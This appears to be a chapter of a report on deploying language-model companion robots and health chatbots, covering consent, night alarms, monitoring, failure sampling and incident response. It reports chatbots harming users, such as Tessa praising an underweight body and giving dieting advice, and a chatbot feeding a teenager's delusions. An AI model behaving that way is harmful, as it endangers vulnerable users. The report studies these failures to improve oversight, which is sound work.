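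Newer robots use language models to talk, and most research on them so far is about whether people would want one. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake et al., 2026) reports on focus groups with 17 older people in London and interviews with 8 outpatients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment who had used the robot at home for a week. The study had no control group because it was about acceptability. Participants thought the robot might help lonely people, but they complained about slow replies, badly timed turns and shallow conversation, and worried about privacy and robots replacing human contact.

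The team then tried to improve the conversation. Zhang and Qin report that a version running on GPT-4o replied faster and seemed more natural, but that ratings of companionship hardly changed. Better models will keep improving the conversation, though these results give little reason to assume that this will make anyone feel accompanied.

### Does the comfort depend on deception?

In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against robot companions for older people. They argued that a robot's company can make someone much happier only if she is mistaken about what the robot is. If she is comforted because she believes it is glad to see her, her comfort rests on a false belief and, in their view, does her no real good, however pleasant it feels. They held that people who build or hand out such robots intending this effect are deceiving her. Robert Sparrow had earlier argued much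 the same about robot pets, adding that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately.

One reply to the Sparrows is that people can knowingly enjoy a pretence, as they do at the theatre. Their argument assumes that users benefit only if they hold a false belief about the robot, which is partly an empirical claim. What users say about their robots doesn't settle whether they hold that belief. Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) reports that Korean users called their robots "human" or "family", and none called them machines or dolls, but plenty of people call a dog family without being confused about dogs. Users' behaviour is probably better evidence. A man who tells his robot about his childhood may be playing along, but one who won't go out because the robot would be lonely probably believes it has feelings.

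Staff can tell residents that Paro, the robotic seal, is a machine, but someone with advanced dementia may be unable to remember this. Defenders argue that comfort matters in itself, and that withholding the seal would take away her comfort without helping her understand what it is. Critics can answer that dignity matters too, and that her younger self might have hated to be seen cradling a toy.

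Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, reviewed 248 publications and found no agreement on deception. Some writers treat it as wrong by definition. Others weigh it against benefits such as reduced stress or more conversation with relatives, and suggest that accepting some deception may make these benefits easier to achieve. The review lists deception among 13 unsettled questions and deliberately doesn't judge the arguments. Its search dates from early 2023, so it largely predates robots with language models.

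The Sparrows' charge is harder to answer when the robot speaks. Paro only moves and cries, and the resident decides what that means. Hyodol greets people at the door with "Welcome home! I've been waiting for you", according to *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*. Somebody chose to include that false statement, and a deployer can ask for it to be removed. Staff can also avoid false statements. If a resident asks whether Paro is a real seal, they can say, "He's a robot. Would you like to hold him?" They needn't correct her every time she calls him a good boy, though Hung and colleagues think some residents may need reminding that he's a robot.

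### Do robots replace visits or prompt them?

The Sparrows also expected financial pressure to make care homes substitute robots for staff. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, think large-scale replacement is unlikely. They drew on interviews with 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland, many of whom found Pepper cold and incapable of a relationship. The interviews show that people don't want robots to replace carers, but this is a weak reason for confidence because the decision will often belong to managers who have to keep to a budget.

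A better argument for these robots is that human contact can be unkind or embarrassing, while a robot doesn't judge or lose patience when someone repeats a question. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of different carers. Pepper can't bathe anyone, so she was imagining a future machine, and her view may be unusual. Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026) surveyed 235 Portuguese adults for *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* and found them much more willing to accept robots for housework than for bathing or dressing. Homes should ask each resident what they would prefer.

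Hung and colleagues saw both effects in their Canadian work. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker, used to watch the Paro sessions from a distance because staff invited only English speakers. When a researcher offered her the robotic seal, she hugged it and talked about her white cat and missing her family. The robot prompted the conversation, but someone had to be there to continue it. When the team returned after the project to collect a Paro, they found that staff had left residents alone with it.

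The two hopes for these robots are in tension. Because a robot saves no staff time if a member of staff has to stay beside it, it can save time only by keeping residents occupied while nobody is with them, which is what the Sparrows feared. Leineweber and colleagues see a similar oddity in the claim that social robots free carers to socialise, since socialising is the job the robots take over. A home that mainly wants to save time would do better with a machine for practical tasks, such as carrying laundry.

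### Consent and later refusal

A resident who understands what the robot is and what it records can decide for herself whether to have one. If she can't, local law determines who decides. In England, relatives can decide for her only if they hold legal authority, such as a power of attorney for health and welfare. Otherwise the home has to decide in her best interests and record why.

A signature at the start is not enough, because a resident can't be expected to remember it or to know that she may change her mind. Inoue and colleagues got consent from families or guardians, asked residents themselves where possible, and had staff check on the day whether each person was willing. They also excluded anyone who disliked animals or plush toys or who recoiled when the robot Paro appeared.

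Hung and colleagues describe Mr Lee, who had advanced dementia and no family to give consent for him. A care aide who knew him noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others used the robot, and argued for including him. During the sessions, staff watched for withdrawal or turning away. This is a humane approach, but people who want a project to succeed may notice smiles more readily than frowns. A home can guard against this by writing down in advance how each resident shows dislike, and by ending the session at the first sign of it. If a resident shows dislike on two or three separate days, that counts as a refusal.

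### Where the robot goes and what it records

The common room is the easiest place to start, because staff are nearby and residents can move away. Inoue and colleagues reported no harm from their hour-long sessions there, but that is little evidence that a robot is safe in a bedroom overnight. Staff should stay for everyone's first few sessions, and for all sessions with a resident who can't call for help or put the robot down. Homes should keep wheeled robots out of corridors where people use walkers. They also need a routine for cleaning furry robots that residents share.

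Before the robot enters a bedroom, the home should know what each sensor collects, whether it leaves the building, who can see it and when it is deleted. Cameras should be off during washing and dressing, with a physical cover that a resident can check. A roommate has to agree too. Staff have their own interest here, because a manager could use the recordings to monitor their work, so the home should say in writing whether it will. (If the robot infers emotions from faces or voices, the EU notice duty described earlier applies.)

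Data collected by a robot can also be used for new purposes. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* estimated who was at risk of depression from records of how people interacted with Hyodol, a talking doll, without using a questionnaire. The method was highly sensitive but raised many false alarms. People who agree to use the doll have not agreed to psychiatric screening, and should be asked separately.

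### A resident reports chest pain at night

At 3 a.m. a resident tells the robot by her bed, "There's a weight on my chest." The night carer has to know within a minute or so. If the carer can't rule out a heart attack, they have to call an ambulance immediately, without waiting for permission from the senior person on call, who should be told next. Her family and doctor can be told afterwards, unless one of them is needed for a decision about treatment.

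| What has to happen | How it can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hears her | Staff have muted it for privacy, or she speaks too softly | Keep the call bell within reach, and tell her when the robot can't hear |
| Its software recognises the danger | "A weight" isn't on the keyword list, and the robot offers a breathing exercise | Test it with the phrases residents really use |
| The alert leaves the room | The wifi or the supplier's server is down | Have the robot send a regular signal, and alert staff if it stops |
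| The alert reaches someone awake | It goes to her daughter's phone or an office inbox | Send it to the night carer, then to a second person after 60 seconds |
| The carer finds her | The robot is still registered to another room | Update the record every time the robot moves |
| The carer acts | She now says she's fine, and the last ten alerts were false | Show her exact words, and require a check at the bedside |

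If each of the six steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the full sequence works only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 99% per step, it works 94% of the time, which is still too low for a home to rely on the robot as its alarm. In their review, Zhang and Qin found no study that ran the full sequence, from detecting a change to bringing in a relative or professional.

The robot could make her less safe. Without it, she would probably have pressed the call bell, but now she may think that telling the robot has alerted the staff. It should therefore say something like "I'm alerting the night staff. Please press your red button as well", and it shouldn't say that someone is coming until a carer has acknowledged the alert. Paro can't pass on messages, so if a resident confides in it at night, it will respond with a sympathetic cry, but the staff won't be alerted.

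The resident might also tell the robot, "Don't bother anyone." Another of the 13 unsettled questions is whether a robot may override a person's wishes to protect her. A home can avoid most of this problem by telling residents beforehand that the robot always reports chest pain, trouble breathing and falls. Less urgent alerts, such as several days of low mood, can go to a named nurse for the next working day. The home should rehearse the chest pain case at night, from several bedrooms, before anyone depends on the robot.

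### Measuring the effect on human contact

A care home can check whether a robot is displacing people by choosing a few ordinary days and noting every 15 minutes whether each resident is with a person, with only the robot, or alone. It can do this before the robot arrives and again one and three months afterward, and use its visitor log to count family visits. Satisfaction surveys won't show whether human contact has fallen, because a resident can like the robot and still see less of other people.

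Introducing robots in half the units first, chosen at random, helps show whether they displace human contact. If residents were with another person in 30% of observations before the robots came and 24% afterwards, while the units without robots stayed at 30%, the robots have probably displaced some contact. If the figure rises because residents gather around the robotic seal and talk to each other, that counts as human contact and is a good reason to keep the robot. The home should decide beforehand how large a fall would end the placement, because staff may have come to rely on the quiet hour by the time the results are in.

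### Taking the robot away

In December 2024 the American company Embodied told customers that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. Its robot Moxie, which cost about $800, was a companion that helped young children practise social skills. Moxie depended on the company's servers to hold a conversation, so it would soon stop working, and most owners could not expect a refund. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children. It later released software that let owners run Moxie from their own computers if they had the skills to set it up.

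The children could at least have the closure explained to them. A resident with dementia may ask every morning where the robot is, and learn each time that it is gone. The trials of attachment to chatbots described earlier didn't test robots that stay in someone's room all day, so nobody knows how much worse this loss would be. But four of the five women who lived with a robot for 18 months did not want to give it up.

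Before buying a robot, a care home should test what it can still do without an internet connection. The contract should require several months' notice before the service shuts down, the return or deletion of recordings, and software that keeps basic functions running if the supplier fails. Staff can then reduce the sessions gradually and have a person spend that time with the resident, or try a plush version if the resident mainly liked holding the robot. If the robot also sends alerts, the home has to have another alarm working before the servers shut down.

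## Monitoring in use and responding to incidents

Once a system is in routine use, nobody reads most of its conversations, and some of its failures will be too rare to have appeared in any trial. The deployer therefore has to use records to monitor how the system is doing, and needs a plan for responding to serious failures.

### What to record

For each conversation, the deployer should record the transcript, the system's actions, the time of every alarm and handover, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy text in use. Without the versions, staff can't work out which conversations a faulty update affected.

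| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Share of a random sample with a serious error or omission | Reviewers overlook some omissions too |
| Missed escalations | Cases that needed a human, among conversations with no alarm | They are rare, so a small sample may contain none |
| Needless escalations | Share of handovers that staff judge unnecessary | Cutting these often means missing more real cases |
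| Time to a human | Minutes from the request or alarm to a person's first reply | The average leaves out people who gave up waiting |
| Repeat contacts | Same person and problem within a week, through any channel | Someone who gives up looks like a success |
| Complaints | Number per 10,000 conversations | People who don't know that the advice was wrong don't complain |
| Heavy use | Daily use over several weeks, especially at night | Some people just have a lot of questions |

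The deployer should calculate each of these measures separately by language and age group. A telephone system can also log how often callers have to repeat themselves and when they switch languages. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Polaris logs both. If older Spanish speakers have to repeat themselves three times as often as other callers, the speech recognition is probably at fault, and the overall average may barely show the difference.

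Some harm is visible only across many conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that others lose sleep or withdraw from people even though the chatbot never writes anything openly unsafe. A service that people use every day therefore needs monitoring per person as well as per conversation.

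### Why ratings miss harm

A thumbs-down button collects little feedback, though many deployers may want to rely on it because it costs almost nothing. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe an assistant that their hospital in Brussels gave doctors to search and summarise patients' records. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors rated only 47 of the 815 replies they could rate (5.8%), giving 25 a thumbs-up and 22 a thumbs-down. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months 1,028 people used it, but the volume of feedback fell.

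The ratings were also unreliable. One doctor gave a thumbs-up to a reply while commenting that it had described an eye operation wrongly. Griot and colleagues suggest that busy doctors gave no feedback when a reply was good enough, and they recommend also logging indirect signals, such as how soon the user asks another question.

These users were clinicians, who can often recognise a wrong answer. Most patients can't, so their ratings will probably miss more errors. The woman on warfarin might rate the chatbot highly and take the ibuprofen. Satisfaction scores have the same weakness and may also leave out people who abandoned the conversation.

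User comments are worth reading because they can help identify the cause of a problem. Several doctors in Brussels complained that the assistant left out information, and one asked why it seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology. The hospital's software had not indexed the pathology results correctly.

### Estimating what the detector misses

To find out how many failures there are, staff have to read some conversations that nobody complained about and no detector flagged. If a service has 100,000 conversations in a month and its detector flags 2,000 of them, staff read a random sample of the 2,000 and another of the remaining 98,000.

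| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Number that staff read | 200 | 1,000 |
| Failures they find | 60 | 2 |
| Estimated failures in the whole group | 600 | 196 |

In the flagged sample, 30% are failures, which implies about 600 failures among all 2,000 flagged cases. In the unflagged sample, 0.2% are failures, which implies about 196 among all 98,000 unflagged cases. The detector therefore catches about 600 of 796 failures, or 75%.

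That figure is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on two conversations. One more failure in the sample would have added 98 to the estimate. The 95% range for failures among the unflagged conversations runs from roughly 24 to 708, so the detector could be catching anywhere from 46% to 96%. (The 600 is uncertain too, but by much less in proportion.)

The first task for the following month is to decide whether to read the rest of the flagged conversations. Staff have read 200 of the 2,000, so the other 1,800 probably contain about 540 failures. That may be acceptable if a failure means a late parcel, but if it means a patient gets the wrong dose, staff should read them all, which would take another 90 hours at three minutes each.

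The second decision is whether to read more unflagged conversations. If staff read 4,000 and found failures at the same rate, they would find eight, and the range for the share of failures the detector catches would narrow to between 61% and 88%. This would take another 150 hours, which is worthwhile if the result could change a decision, for instance if the deployer would replace a detector that caught fewer than 60%. A less time-consuming option is to keep reading 1,000 a month and combine three months. With six failures in 3,000, the range would be 58% to 89%, but this only works if nobody has changed the system during those months.

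Staff can find more failures per hour by reading unflagged conversations that look suspicious, such as those in which the person rephrased a question three times or came back within a week. A grader model can help pick them, within the limits described earlier. These conversations have to be kept out of the random sample because they would make the failure rate look far higher than it is. Staff also need to read extra conversations from small groups of users. If 3% of users write in Turkish, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 30 of theirs, and even if staff find no failures in those 30, the true failure rate for that group could be nearly 10%.

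### Changes that undo earlier tests

Test results apply to one version of a system. A new model may escalate at a very different level of confidence, as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did in the experiments described earlier. A chatbot given a new instruction to keep replies short may leave out the sentence about when to call an ambulance. If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 but leaves the old page where the chatbot can find it, the chatbot may keep quoting the 30-day period.

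The hospital in Brussels first tests each new model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own tasks. Selected doctors then use the model in real work for a fixed period, which is longer for bigger changes, and the hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to give it to everyone. The hospital can also trace each reply to the model version that produced it.

A deployer whose system serves patients or customers can have staff try a new version first, then release it to a small share of users. It should rerun all earlier tests, add a test for every past incident, and keep the previous version ready to restore. These steps don't help if the supplier can change the system without telling the deployer, so the contract should forbid unannounced changes.

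### The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa

Psychologists at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities designed the chatbot Tessa to prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. It was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk but did not yet have a disorder. It took them through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. The researchers used a screening survey to direct women who already had a disorder to other help, including NEDA's helpline.

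*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers monitored Tessa, a chatbot whose replies they had written in advance. Every month from December 2019 to May 2020, they divided the transcripts among seven reviewers, who covered more than 150,000 messages, about a third of them from users, in at most 60 hours. The reviewers found that Tessa's automatic praise could be harmful. When one user said that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, Tessa replied that it was awesome that she could recognise a moment of confidence. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. After 10 March 2020, it found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments.

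*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* correctly argues that even this version's design was not truly rule-based, because it included an algorithm that judged the tone of a user's message. But Chan and colleagues trace the harmful praise to fixed text, and the tone algorithm was part of their remedy.

In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now produce sentences that no specialist had written. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Cass and NEDA disagreed about whether NEDA knew of the change. Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved.

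There were at least two warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack" like crisps. Cass quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it came from Tessa's prewritten text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the original designers, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that early in 2023 the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, and that Cass dealt with that too. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

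Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and promoting Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from a years-long eating disorder, read about this in May 2023 and asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A doctor might give some patients that advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder.

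Maxwell posted about the conversation online. NEDA at first dismissed her claims and later deleted its denial, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell had sent it the screenshots. Morris (2023) reported the next day, in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*, that NEDA had conceded that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information.

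NEDA's final response was fast, but its earlier ones had only fixed individual replies and left the generative feature running. A change log requiring NEDA's signature would have shown who approved the upgrade and who wrote the line about snacks. Monthly reviews by specialists, which had taken about ten hours a month in 2020, would probably have caught the diet advice before Maxwell did. Withdrawing the chatbot was also harder on users because NEDA was closing its helpline at around the same time.

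### Responding to an incident

Suppose a pharmacy updates its information about medicines on a Monday. On Thursday, a reviewer finds that the pharmacy's chatbot has told a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe.

The pharmacy should first switch off the chatbot's answers about medicines and show a pharmacist's number in their place. Staff need to save the logs and the current version before they restore the old one, or they may never find the cause of the problem. Someone on duty must be allowed to take these steps without calling a meeting. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety organisation ECRI, wants hospitals to decide who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. The article distinguishes between the authority to override a system immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide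 that it is safe to restart. Someone may well be allowed to override the system but not to decide that it is safe to restart. A drill will show whether the person on the night shift knows how to switch off the chatbot's answers.

Staff should then find everyone who may have had the same advice. They can search all conversations since Monday for mentions of blood thinners and painkillers, and include patients whose records list warfarin even if they never mentioned it to the chatbot. A pharmacist should phone these people the same day, because someone who is already bleeding may not read a message. The pharmacist has to explain what the chatbot got wrong, what to do now, and which symptoms mean they should go to hospital.

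If the chatbot added a note to a patient's file, staff should then mark the note as wrong so that the next clinician doesn't rely on it. The pharmacy should also correct any false public statements it has made, and it shouldn't deny a complaint before someone has read the transcript.

To find the cause, staff can replay the man's conversation with the old text and then with the new text. If only the new text produces the error, they may find that an editor shortened a paragraph and cut the warning about blood thinners. They still have to explain why the checker passed the reply and why no test covered this case, because otherwise a similar edit could cause another incident.

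The pharmacy should report the incident to the supplier, any regulator entitled to know, and a body that collects such reports. Someone whose targets don't depend on the chatbot should decide whether to restart it. Reasonable conditions would be that the chatbot now handles the failed conversation and a range of variants well, that it still passes all the earlier tests, and that staff read every conversation about medicines for the first week. If nobody has found the cause of the failure, the topic involved should stay switched off.

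Monitoring a chatbot and responding to incidents are easier if the service can run without it. A deployer that has dismissed its telephone staff will hesitate to switch the chatbot off even when it should. ECRI ranks being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems second on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

### Who collects reports

According to ECRI, healthcare still has no central body that tracks how often AI tools give wrong answers and how often those answers reach a patient. In many countries, including Britain, companies must report harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices, and a chatbot that counts as a medical device should fall under those rules. Reiter points out that no comparable duty covers chatbots in general.

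In August 2026 ECRI opened its reporting network to errors by AI tools. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. It is free and confidential, and its staff investigate each report and share their findings with the person who sent it. Schabacker said in November that reports on AI had begun to arrive. He also said that ECRI had a contract from the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, but he gave no timetable.

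ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output. The 35% figure may be the most useful of the three, because people can't report errors they don't recognise.

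ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains that ECRI ranked chatbots first for 2026 partly because they sound expert when they are wrong. One chatbot told ECRI's testers that they could place an electrode from an electrosurgical device over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. ECRI advises health systems to set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and audit the tools regularly. The ranking reflects experts' judgement, not a count of injuries. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI tested only general chatbots, not those designed for health, so the ranking is weak evidence about a hospital's own system.

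Public databases accept reports from anyone. The AI Incident Database's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) is one of dozens of news reports filed there under the Tessa case. These databases are a good source of test cases, but they depend on what journalists and volunteers notice, and their summaries can be exaggerated. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry about a Danish study of psychiatric records, states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. But the researchers say their study doesn't establish a causal link.

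### Harm found in health records

That study, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, is the source of the 38 cases mentioned near the start. The researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 people. Two of them then read every note independently. They saw signs of potential harm in 38 patients, most often delusions (11), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

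The 38 cases can't be turned into a rate, because the notes have the gaps mentioned earlier and the search would miss any note that mentioned only Replika or "an AI app". In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard attributed part of the rise in notes that mention chatbots to greater awareness among staff.

Records can nevertheless reveal harm that a deployer would never see in its own data. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week without sleep, with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. After confiscating her phone, they found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The company behind the chatbot would have seen only a very keen user. She also had a fever, and doctors investigated physical causes,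 so the case doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed.

A hospital can use this method more precisely on its own chatbot because it holds both the conversations and the records. It could check how many patients came to the emergency department within three days of the chatbot telling them they could wait. It would need to compare them with similar patients who had spoken to a nurse, because some people get worse whatever advice they receive. Clinicians could also start asking patients about chatbots routinely, as Østergaard recommends.

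### Reading private conversations

In a safety review, strangers read what people thought they were telling a machine. Liu warns that companies may keep conversations to improve their models, and that combining them with other data over time makes a person easier to identify, even with names removed. Measuring heavy use requires such long records, so the checks that could reveal dependence are also the most intrusive.

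Privacy promises often leave it unclear whether anyone will review conversations. TechTarget reports that OpenAI promised not to train models on ChatGPT Health conversations or sell users' data. A patient could easily take this to mean that nobody will read the conversations, which these promises don't cover.

Strict privacy makes review less useful. To protect patients, Griot and colleagues classified the conversations in their pilot from the first message and an automatically generated title, without looking at the replies. This was enough to find out what doctors used the assistant for, but it couldn't have shown how often the assistant was wrong.

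A workable compromise is to separate the two kinds of reading. Software can remove names and contact details from the random sample before review, since reviewers don't need to know who the person is. They do need to know when responding to an alarm about suicide or a dangerous dose, because they may have to phone the person. In both cases the deployer should log who opened which conversation, delete transcripts after a fixed period, and keep them away from marketing.

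People should know before they start typing that staff may read their conversations. They could be shown a short, accurate notice such as "Our nurses read some conversations to check that the advice is safe." This may discourage some people from mentioning things they are ashamed of, which is a real drawback in a mental health service. But patients who find out afterwards may stop confiding in the clinic altogether.

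### Whether to share usage data with outsiders

Researchers outside the companies mostly can't check any of this. Reiter complains that only the vendors get usage data and user feedback, and that they treat both as commercial secrets. He wants governments to make vendors report safety problems and to give users an easy way to report them too. Liu likewise calls for adverse-event reports and independent safety evaluations. Østergaard objects that companies currently decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough.

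The case against sharing rests on privacy as well as commercial interests. Conversations about health are hard to anonymise, since a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Users who agreed to let a hospital check their conversations have not agreed to let a university do so. Reiter accepts that confidentiality makes sharing difficult, and that health providers may also fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation. A company that publishes its failures could appear worse than a competitor that never checked for them.

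Much of the disagreement is about transcripts, but a lot of useful information doesn't require them. A deployer could publish how many conversations it had, how many of them its staff read, how staff chose which to read, and how many failures they found at each level of severity. If the law required all deployers to publish these figures, the first to disclose its failures would no longer be at a disadvantage. For questions that need transcripts, researchers could work inside the deployer's secure system with conversations from users who have agreed. Those users may differ from the rest, which makes it harder to estimate failure rates but matters much less for discovering new kinds of failure.
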